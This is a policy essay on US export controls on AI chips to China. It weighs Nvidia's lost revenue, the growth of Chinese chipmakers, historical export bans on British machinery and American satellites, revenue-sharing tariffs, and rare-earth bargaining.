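China was already subsidizing its chip industry in 2014, well before the American controls on AI chips. It has since spent more than $150 billion, according to *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025), published by the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank. In 2020 Beijing tried to make companies adopt Chinese chips, and Xi Jinping called for a supply system that was "independently controllable". The steps of 2020 may partly be a reaction to Washington, which had begun cutting off Huawei in 2019, but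 the subsidies started too early to be one.

Since 2025 Beijing has applied this policy directly to Nvidia. Chinese companies ordered 700,000 H20s after Washington lifted its ban that summer, according to American Compass, but in August officials told them to stop. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's televised remark about addiction insulting, and that this encouraged regulators to act. His remark may therefore have made the US policy of keeping China dependent through sales harder to carry out.

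Beijing then stopped companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Smith and Burack note that Beijing remained open to buying the stronger B30A, which China could not yet match. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because "they want semiconductor independence".

The limited H200 purchases that Beijing has allowed for training follow the same pattern. Analysts quoted in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. But the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

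This policy supports the claim that sales would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Chinese officials evidently agree with Sacks about that, since Beijing would have no reason to make its AI companies go without American chips if the chips did no harm to Huawei. But the policy undermines the claim that sales would keep China dependent, because the same officials control imports. Alibaba or Tencent might happily have stayed on Nvidia for another decade, as Western manufacturers did with Chinese rare earths, but the Chinese government won't let them.

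### What has happened to Chinese chipmakers

TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the market research firm IDC's count of AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026.

| Supplier | Share of shipments | Chips shipped | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 | more than 300,000 |
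| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | | |
| Cambricon | 5% | | |
| Kunlunxin | 4% | | |
| Hygon | 3% | | |

Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier. Nvidia's figure may include H200s that got no further than Hong Kong, since the first deliveries to large mainland customers came only in August. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei acknowledged that reliable figures are hard to get. IDC's numbers for the first half of the year don't support Xu's claim.

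Cambricon's revenue doubled from a year earlier to a company record of 3.5 billion yuan ($530 million) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Nvidia sold more than four times as much in China in roughly the same months from its licensed H200-generation chips alone. Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan of revenue from 2026 through 2028. It took in 9.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so its revenue in 2027 and 2028 would have to average more than three times its likely 2026 total.

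Huang blames the controls for the rise of these competitors. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), he told the Associated Press that Nvidia had "about 95 per cent market share" in China before the controls and that the Chinese companies had since become "giants". Castellano (2026) makes the same case to investors in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. He argues that the controls have given Huawei and Cambricon the many customers that subsidies alone could not, and that the new rule on renting chips abroad will push Chinese companies to build more data centers at home. In his scenario, Chinese companies ship about 9 million AI chips a year by 2030.

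Market share exaggerates the effect. If Washington or Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out of China, Huawei's share rises even if Huawei doesn't make more chips. Shipments are more informative. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than the year before and Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, so Huawei replaced at most about half of the loss, and with weaker chips.

The effect of American sales on Huawei also depends on what limits its output. At present the limits are memory and manufacturing, as the production estimates in the previous section show, and Huawei would probably sell everything it can make even if Nvidia were free to compete. More American sales would then take few customers from it, which puts China closer to the last column of the earlier table. If Huawei solves its memory problem and has to look for buyers, competition from Nvidia would hurt it more. The effect on software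 depends instead on who uses the chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) describes a market where Chinese chips have most of the sales but Nvidia's are still used for the hardest work. If the best labs had to train on Ascends, Huawei would learn more from them than from any number of customers who only run finished models.

### Would China have done this anyway?

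Smith and Burack think that selling chips to China would not slow its drive for self-sufficiency, because Xi wants it for political reasons. They expect that Chinese companies would buy from Nvidia only until Huawei caught up. Gregory Allen took a similar view of China's motives when the export controls were new.

Huang can fairly point to Nvidia's old market share in reply. By 2022 Beijing had been subsidizing chips for eight years, and Chinese AI companies still bought nearly everything from Nvidia. They had no commercial reason to accept a worse product until the controls made any company that relied on Nvidia worry about the next rule from Washington. Smith and Burack also wrote in October 2025 that a ban would not send customers to Chinese competitors because none existed. Huawei's sales since then have made that claim look wrong.

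Both accounts can be partly right. The Chinese government wanted independence long before 2022, and the controls made Chinese companies want it too. If so, the dependence argument was strong before 2022 and has been weakening since. Lifting the controls would not restore the pre-2022 situation, because Chinese companies know that Washington could reimpose the controls, and Beijing now decides what those companies may import.

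American companies have also shown that a determined customer can eventually leave Nvidia's CUDA software. American Compass points out that the largest cloud companies are designing their own chips and that leading AI labs are making their software work on several kinds of chip. The comparison with China is imperfect because those companies can have TSMC make their chips with the best foreign memory, and Huawei can't. For China, making enough good chips to replace Nvidia's is harder than rewriting the software.

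Phillips-Robins and Tan propose allowing only chips that match China's own, which might get some of the benefit while giving up less. Nvidia could still compete with Huawei and keep some Chinese developers on its software. Buyers would gain little in speed, so they would choose Nvidia mainly for CUDA, and sales would be a measure of how much they depend on it. Beijing could still refuse the imports.

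### Whether Washington could use the dependence

The United States has shown that a cut-off can work. In April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE stopped most of its operations. But within three months, after an appeal from Xi, President Trump lifted the ban in return for a fine and new management. By then the ban had shown Chinese technology companies the risk of depending on American parts.

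Refusing to sell China more chips would hurt it more gradually than the ban hurt ZTE, as models outgrow the hardware and old chips fail. Cutting off rented computing power works faster, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 shows that Washington is willing to do it. Yet in announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict here because a customer who expects to be cut off will stockpile chips and pay for a substitute. A credible threat therefore also shortens the dependence it relies on.

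### Data that would separate the accounts

The export rules have changed so often since 2022 that researchers could compare what Chinese companies did after each change. If controls drive the switch to Chinese chips, orders for Huawei's chips should have jumped after Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and slowed when it reversed the ban in July. But Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20 almost immediately after the reversal, so companies could choose freely for only a few weeks. Order books from those weeks would be unusually useful for testing this.

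Researchers could also compare AI chips with kinds of chips the United States never restricted. If Chinese suppliers have gained ground equally fast in both, industrial policy probably explains most of the change. If they have gained much faster in AI chips, even after allowing for the extra subsidies AI receives, the controls explain more of the change.

As long as Huawei sells all the chips it makes, American chip exports mostly add to China's computing power. If Huawei's Ascend chips begin to pile up unsold or fall in price whenever Nvidia's chips become available, Nvidia is taking customers from Huawei.

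The measure of software dependence is which chips leading Chinese labs use to train their models. In 2025, American Compass cited a finding that only two of 22 notable Chinese models had reportedly been trained on Chinese chips. If that share rose sharply while Nvidia's chips were still available, it would mean that CUDA did little to keep labs from switching. If it rose only after the labs lost access to Nvidia's chips, Huang would have a better case that sales had kept them dependent.

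## What refusing to sell costs the seller

Even if selling chips to China doesn't keep it dependent, refusing to sell could reduce the technological advantage the United States wants to protect. A company that loses customers has less money for research. Buyers in other countries may look for a supplier whose government interferes less, and engineers who learn a competitor's software may stay with it.

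The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the seller can find another buyer. If a company refuses orders worth X, resells a share r of the goods at the same price, and spends a share ρ of its revenue on research, its research budget falls by

ρ(1 − r)X

Nvidia spent 7.7 percent of its revenue on research in the quarter that ended in April 2026. At that rate, refusing $20 billion of Chinese orders would cut its research spending by about $1.5 billion if nobody else bought the chips, but by only about $150 million if other customers bought 90 percent of them.

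### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

British inventors mechanized cotton spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, and Parliament tried to keep their machines in the country. In 1774 it banned the export of tools used to make cotton and linen. In 1781 it extended the ban to more textile machines and to models and plans of them, and in 1785 to many ironworking tools. A 1719 law already forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad.

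The machines reached other countries anyway. By 1784 Johann Gottfried Brügelmann was spinning cotton near Düsseldorf with copies of Richard Arkwright's water-powered machines. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English mill, memorized the designs of its machines, sailed to New York in 1789 and had a working copy in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Lieven Bauwens, a merchant from Ghent, smuggled spinning machines out in pieces and hired English workers to run them.

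Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so it took about 15 years to reach Germany and 21 to reach the United States. The ban may have caused some of that delay, but foreign mechanics also lacked the skills to build such machines.

In 1824 a parliamentary committee heard evidence on both bans. Machine makers complained that the law was creating their foreign competitors. A French mill owner who couldn't buy a machine from Manchester could hire Manchester workmen to build one in France, and their workshop would then build more for other customers. The machine makers thought they could undersell such workshops if Parliament let them export.

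Parliament repealed the ban on emigration that year but kept the one on machinery, so a mechanic could legally take his knowledge of a machine abroad but not the machine itself. From 1825 the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, licensed some exports. It generally allowed steam engines and machine tools but not the main spinning machines, so foreigners could buy the tools to make what Britain refused to sell them. Since January 2026 the United States has done the reverse, licensing exports of the H200 chip while tightly controlling chipmaking equipment.

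Cotton manufacturers were the ban's strongest supporters, because they did not want foreign mills to have equally good machines. The historian A. E. Musson pointed out in *The "Manchester School" and Exportation of Machinery* (1972) that Manchester businessmen who argued for free trade in other goods defended this exception. The machine makers argued against the ban again before a committee in 1841, when a slump had left them short of orders. By then smuggling and the licensing system had made the ban hard to defend. The committee recommended repealing it, and Parliament did so in 1843.

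Britain's machinery exports grew from well under £1 million a year in the early 1840s to nearly £4 million in 1860. Foreign demand would have grown anyway as other countries industrialized, but the repeal of the export ban let British companies meet it. Platt Brothers of Oldham became one of the world's largest makers of textile machinery and equipped many of Japan's early cotton mills. In 1933 Japan overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth.

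The machine makers and the cotton manufacturers had both judged their own interests correctly, although what the cotton manufacturers feared took 90 years to happen, and low Japanese wages were a major cause. In the dispute over AI chips, Nvidia is like the machine makers, and American AI developers are like the cotton manufacturers, because they compete with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. Refusing to sell could hurt Nvidia and still help the United States as a whole if it protects the more valuable of the two industries.

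### American satellites under arms-export rules

Chinese Long March rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in January 1995 and February 1996. The manufacturers, Hughes and Space Systems/Loral, helped investigate, partly because insurers wanted an explanation before covering more launches. After the second failure, Loral led a review that questioned the Chinese account of the guidance system's failure, and its findings reached Chinese engineers without an export licence. Rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles, so the advice could also have had a military use.

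A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated, but Congress acted before the committee had finished. In October 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's dual-use list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. The public version of the Cox Report, released in May 1999, concluded that help from Loral and Hughes had made Chinese rockets more reliable. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

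The new rules applied to every country, including close allies. A Canadian operator now needed State Department approval to buy an American satellite, and often to discuss its technical details with the manufacturer. A European satellite with American parts came under the same rules. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer, responded by offering satellites without the controlled parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

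The American industry often says that its share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. The rules can explain only part of that fall. The comparison starts four years before they took effect, and the telecommunications bust around 2001 cut orders while European manufacturers were merging into stronger companies. Buyers also ordered only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year, so one order could change a country's share by five percentage points.

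A 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force is more useful, because companies estimated their own losses. They attributed about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to the controls, or nearly $600 million a year. They had a reason to exaggerate, and could not be sure they would have won every order without the controls. Still, the survey and Alcatel's new product make it hard to doubt that the rules drove some customers away.

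Congress let the president relax the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Sales to China remained forbidden. The government had decided it could refuse sales to China without making its allies go through the same procedure, so much of the earlier cost had been avoidable.

### Studies of more recent controls

The best-known measurement of what recent controls cost American companies is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and three co-authors. They used supply-chain records to find American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls, then compared them with similar companies. The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million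 in market value per company and about $130 billion in all. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

The suppliers dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries. For these companies, r in the formula above was close to zero. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of all future losses, including any from Chinese retaliation, rather than a yearly cost.

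*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that a complete end to American semiconductor sales in China would cost the industry $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut its research spending by 24 percent, or about $14 billion. The estimate comes from a simulation and covers ordinary chips as well as AI chips. It also assumes that companies cut research when they lose Chinese sales, but Nvidia's accounts show that a company can increase research spending instead.

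### Nvidia's revenue from China

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, the last before the controls, Nvidia reported $7.1 billion of revenue from China, about a quarter of its total. According to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia now counts revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters instead of where it ships the goods. The new method raised its reported China revenue for fiscal 2025 from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion.

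The table uses the new method throughout. The annual figures come from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which copies the table in Nvidia's annual report, and the quarterly figures come from Nvidia.

| Period | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
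| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2025 | $9.7 billion | $44.1 billion | 22% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $4.6 billion | $81.6 billion | 6% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in fiscal 2025, more than two years after the first controls, because the company kept designing chips that complied with them. Earlier, when the October 2023 rules stopped sales of its previous China models, China had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" of Nvidia's data-center revenue (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*). Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was 265 percent higher than a year earlier.

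The H20 ban of April 2025 cost Nvidia more. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips and components it could no longer use, and told investors to expect about $8 billion less in H20 sales the following quarter. In that quarter it sold no H20s to customers based in China (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations*). A customer elsewhere bought about $650 million worth, but most buyers outside China could get better chips.

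After the H20 controls, Nvidia also lowered the year's stretch goal for revenue in its executive pay plan from $190 billion to $160 billion, according to TheEnergyMag. Actual revenue was $215.9 billion.

Nvidia's research spending rose too, from $8.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026, while China's share of its revenue fell by more than half. Nvidia might have spent even more if it had made the Chinese sales, but it had operating profits of $53.5 billion in a single quarter, so it is unlikely to be short of research money.

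These figures are an imperfect measure of what American refusals cost, because some of the lost revenue is due to Beijing's limits on imports. In its report for the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia said it had licences for small amounts of H200s but had earned nothing from them, and did not know whether China would let any in. The figures also leave out Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips from cloud providers headquartered outside China.

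### The cloud companies' losses

The latest American restrictions have hurt that rental business most. Before the remote-access rule of November 2026, Oracle had already canceled, under pressure from the Trump administration, a $7 billion deal to lease about 100,000 AI chips to Tencent, according to Stan (2026), in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*. Since the rule, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The count comes from analysts rather than the cloud companies' accounts, and delayed contracts may still go ahead.

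*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes how the losses are spreading. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data-center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

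According to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk. An operator that loses Chinese customers can resell its chips, but it cannot move a half-finished building in Johor to a country with more demand.

American rules aimed at China have made it harder for Malaysian companies to buy American chips, as similar rules did for allied buyers of American satellites in 1999. The satellite buyers could turn to Alcatel, but Malaysian operators have few alternatives, because AMD's chips fall under the same American rules as its competitors' and Huawei can sell all its chips in China. Third countries are therefore unlikely to stop buying from American suppliers soon, though their governments now have a reason to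 welcome Huawei once it has chips to export.

*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) warns of losses that do not appear in any company's revenue. Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who write low-level software for their chips, and American startups build on open-weight models and research that Chinese laboratories produce with rented Nvidia hardware. A complete break would put both at risk. The article comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells data to the chip industry and its investors, but it favors some controls on China. Its point about open research also supports the case for restrictions, because research that helps American startups is further evidence that the rented chips make Chinese laboratories stronger.

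### Whether someone else buys the chips

Nvidia has had more orders than chips for most of the period since the controls began. Huang said in a results announcement from Nvidia (2025) that "cloud GPUs are sold out". A year later, ABC News reported that manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory were still not keeping up with demand. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by 70 percent in the next fiscal year but warned of memory shortages, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). Executives often tell investors that demand is strong, and in this case later sales supported the claim.

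Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, up $19.6 billion from the quarter before. Licensed chip sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the total. If Nvidia lost all of those sales, growth at the same pace would replace the revenue in less than two weeks.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter without any data-center computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would be a 12 percent increase, but because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, revenue per week would rise by only about 4 percent. Either a memory shortage or lost Chinese business could explain the slowdown. Nvidia has also lost more than $2 trillion of market value since its peak in October, ABC News reports, but Huang's resignation and the smuggling inquiries came in the same weeks,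 so nobody can say how much of the loss export controls caused.

The remote-access rule could cost more than the H200 sales were worth. Jefferies expects it to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion, which would be 6 to 9 percent of the company's revenue if that grows by 70 percent as forecast, to about $720 billion. Nvidia would lose less if it could sell the chips to other customers. American cloud companies are waiting for the same Blackwell and Rubin chips, so many of them should sell quickly, unlike the H20.

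When another customer would pay the same price for the same chip, the seller's gain from selling to China (V in Grieco's formula) is close to zero. This largely removes both the objection that refusal weakens the seller and the commercial case for the sale. The objection still applies to chips designed only for China, data centers built for Chinese tenants, and software that benefits from having Chinese users regardless of the demand for hardware.

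The cost of refusing to sell would also return if demand for AI computing fell. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer, and it would owe much of that money even if customers stopped ordering. Nvidia can do without Chinese orders today, but in a downturn it might need them to avoid writing off chips or cutting research. The machine makers of 1841 were in that position when they asked Parliament to let them sell abroad.

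## What makes a concession unilateral

The United States loses little by refusing to sell while other customers want the same chips, but a sale could still be wise if China gave enough in return. Sobolik's maxim allows such a sale because it forbids only unilateral concessions, but he did not explain what would count as enough.

### A test of adequate return

A return can make up for a lost advantage if it meets three conditions:

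- It goes to the state. The state has to repair the loss of security, and profits that stay with a company's shareholders don't help it do so.
- It matters in the same contest. Otherwise the rival is still closer than before.
- It lasts as long as what the seller gave up. A favor that ends in two months is poor payment for a chip that works for five years.

The destroyers-for-bases deal of September 1940 meets all three conditions. The United States gave Britain 50 old destroyers and received 99-year leases on base sites in British territories from Newfoundland to British Guiana. The bases went to the American government, helped defend the Atlantic as the destroyers did, and outlasted the ships. Such a deal is easier to make between friends than between rivals. The Soviet timber that Britain hoped for when it sold the Nene engines in 1946 fails the test, because timber could not help defend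 against the MiG-15, which used a Soviet copy of the engine.

A return can meet all three conditions and still be too small. The condition about the same contest may seem too strict, since governments often trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, such as the release of prisoners. Such a trade can be a good bargain, but it still shrinks the lead, so whoever defends it has to show that the gain was worth it.

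### A share of the revenue

Writing in The Dispatch, Sobolik called the government's 15 percent share of H20 revenue a "negligible kickback". The government received even less than he expected because H20 sales to China did not resume. Its 25 percent share of H200 revenue has brought in more. Its share of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold in its October quarter would be at most $600 million, or about 45 minutes of federal spending. If all 879,000 chips licensed by May had gone to China at $30,000 each, the share would have been about $6.6 billion, less than 1 percent of a year's defense budget.

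The United States government can use its share of the revenue from chip sales to compete with China. Suppose Chinese companies pay $100 for chips that are worth $300 to them, and a tenth of their $200 gain ends up strengthening the military. If a dollar of American defense spending cancels a dollar of Chinese military gain, as in James Morrow's argument, the United States has to spend $20 to offset it. A 25 percent share of the sale price would cover that, but a 15 percent share would not. If a fifth of the gain went to the military, neither share would be enough. But tariff revenue goes into the government's general funds, and Congress does not have to spend it on defense.

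*Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump decided on 25, which Huang accepted. The rate reflects what Nvidia was willing to pay. Nobody seems to have set it by estimating the damage to security, so it would match that damage only by luck.

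Both arrangements may be illegal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because it "bears the indicia of a tax", as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* notes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bans fees for considering a licence application. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, said the authority for the 15 percent deal was "murky" even if it was a side deal outside the licensing process, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US cut of chip export revenue to China raises legal questions* (2025). The annual fee that arms makers pay the State Department is different because a statute provides for it and it does not depend on the value of their exports. The White House said the legality of the chip deal was "still being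 ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*.

For the H200, the administration instead charges a 25 percent import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for a security review before they go to China. The government collects the tariff when they arrive, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains. The charge is not an export tax in form, but it looks a lot like one. It covers only chips that are not intended for use in the United States, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The accounting firm EY (2026) adds that importers cannot claim a drawback, the refund that customs often gives on goods that leave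 the country again.

The courts may never decide, because the company that pays has little reason to sue. Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift". An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that others could sue, including competing chipmakers, American AI companies and customers whose orders arrive late.

Sobolik's deeper objection is that the government now has a financial interest in sales it is supposed to police. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said in 2025 that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". The temptation is weak at $600 million a quarter, but it could grow. Huang put the Chinese market that Nvidia has left behind at about $100 billion a year, 25% of which would be $25 billion. He also said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same fee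 on Blackwell chips. Cameron reports that Trump has also said he thought about having the government take a stake in Nvidia, which would make it part-owner of a company whose licence applications it decides.

### Access to rare earths

China can offer access to the rare earths it refines, which the United States needs more than money. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

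In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, China began to require export licences for these two and five other rare earths. Chinese officials decide case by case who gets a licence. Some carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. At talks in London in June, China promised faster licences, and Washington agreed to lift limits it had just put on exports such as chip-design software. In July, Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the same trade deal on magnets. The magnet deal, which Sobolik's essay doesn't mention, is the best answer to his charge that the H20 concession was unilateral.

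The truce did not last. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. In October China announced its broadest controls so far, which covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's newsletter *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long claimed the same kind of reach over foreign-made chips. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side suspended its newest controls for a year.

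The table shows the status of China's controls in early December 2026. The dates come from Global Rift, from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and, for the last row, from The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
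| Controls on five more rare earths, foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, some industrial diamonds and battery technology | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

Access to rare earths largely meets two of the three conditions. The magnets go to private manufacturers, but some of these build the government's missiles, so the state benefits directly. Missiles are also part of the same military contest as the chips. Access is weaker on the third condition, duration. An H200 works for about five years, while China's latest suspensions of its export controls run for about two months, and it never suspended the licensing requirement for dysprosium. Rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to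 AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Another problem is that China is offering to stop withholding something it sold fairly freely until 2025. If Washington supplies chips in return each time, Beijing has a reason to invent new controls and trade their removal for more chips. Washington did the same thing with chip-design software, restricting it in May 2025 and lifting the restrictions in a trade within weeks.

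Temporary access would be more useful if the United States used the time to build its own mines and magnet factories. But Japan's experience after 2010 suggests that this takes many years, so two months won't help much. Temporary computing power would be a better match for a temporary licence. The United States could let Chinese companies rent chips for as long as the rare earths keep arriving, or release licensed chips in monthly lots.

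### When each side holds something the other needs

China's rare-earth policy follows Sobolik's principle, with the US as the rival. China has a large lead in refining, the US needs the refined product, and Beijing doesn't grant access without getting something in return. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once", and AsiaOne reports that holding back concessions gives Beijing leverage if Washington gets tougher.

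The Congressional Research Service notes that some former officials saw the chip deals as a break with the past American practice of rejecting Chinese attempts to bargain over security controls. There is a good argument for that practice, because it is hard to convince allies that a control is a security measure if Washington will trade it for soybean purchases. But refusing to bargain is practical only if the United States can do without whatever China withholds, and it cannot yet do without China's rare earths.

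This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when both sides follow the principle. Suppose each country gains 5 each month the other supplies it and loses 2 in security each month it supplies the other. The first number in each cell is the American result and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China supplies | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States supplies** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
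| **United States withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

In a single month, each country does better by withholding, whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 instead of 3. If the exchange repeats, a country that withholds gets 5 once and then nothing, because the other stops supplying it. Let δ be the weight a country gives to next month compared with this one. Continuing to supply is better if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 0.4

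In general, the truce can hold only if δ is at least c/b, where c is the harm to a country's security from supplying the other and b is the benefit of being supplied. If a country halves its need for the other's product, b falls from 5 to 2.5 and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8. China's chip industry and America's new mines therefore make the truce more fragile, even though each is sensible on its own. The belief that AI will soon settle the contest also makes the truce more fragile, because a country that expects to win within a year has little reason to care about later shipments.

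The exchange between the United States and China has roughly been one of small retaliations within a larger truce. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China added ten American companies to its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. When the United States restricted remote access to its chips in November, Stuttaford (2026) wondered in *Nvidia* whether Beijing would retaliate by restricting rare earths. It had not done so by early December. Instead, five days after the American rule took effect, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban, though only until late January.

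The model leaves out how long the traded goods last, which favors China. A magnet factory uses up the dysprosium it receives, while a shipment of H200s provides computing power for years. If both countries stopped supplying each other, China would keep more of what it had already received. This matters less at present because Beijing has admitted so few of the chips.

### Good relations as a return

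A calmer relationship with China is the least definite return, but it could be the most valuable. If a war over Taiwan would cost the United States $5 trillion, lowering its probability by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $10 billion, more than the government's share of all licensed chip sales.

Good relations benefit the state and directly affect the military contest, but nobody can tell whether chip sales improve them. China also gains from avoiding a war, so it might be just as calm without the sales. In Shenzhen in November, Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi, while Xi spoke of the need to "manage differences", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry announced an action plan for "strategic stability" but gave no details or timeline.

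The results so far are modest. AsiaOne reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and has not freed two Americans whom Washington considers wrongfully detained. The China director of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counted the easing of the technology embargo among China's gains and concluded that strategically the United States had "gained nothing". That is too harsh if the truce has kept China from cutting off rare earths entirely. But the truce ends on 10 January unless the two presidents extend it, and no specific Chinese promise in return for the H200 has become public. AsiaOne describes the H200 arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing, so it may include undisclosed terms. On the public record, the H200 decision was closer to a unilateral concession than the H20 decision was.

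### Refusing without allies

A refusal can also be unilateral, if a country stops selling a product and its allies don't. The buyer then gets the product from someone else. American export regulations treat a product as available abroad if the buyer can actually get it from a source outside the United States, in comparable quality and in large enough quantity to make US export controls on it ineffective.

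In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Caterpillar lost an order for 200 pipelaying machines, worth about $90 million, to the Japanese company Komatsu. The following June, Reagan extended the ban to European companies that used American technology. European governments wanted the gas and told the companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and the Soviet Union got its pipeline.

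Western governments had set up CoCom in 1949 to avoid this kind of failure. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them, but they agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods, which each government enforced through its own licensing system. A member that wanted to sell a listed product to a communist country had to ask the committee for an exception, and any other member could veto it. The veto protected a country that refused a sale, because it could block its allies from taking the order.

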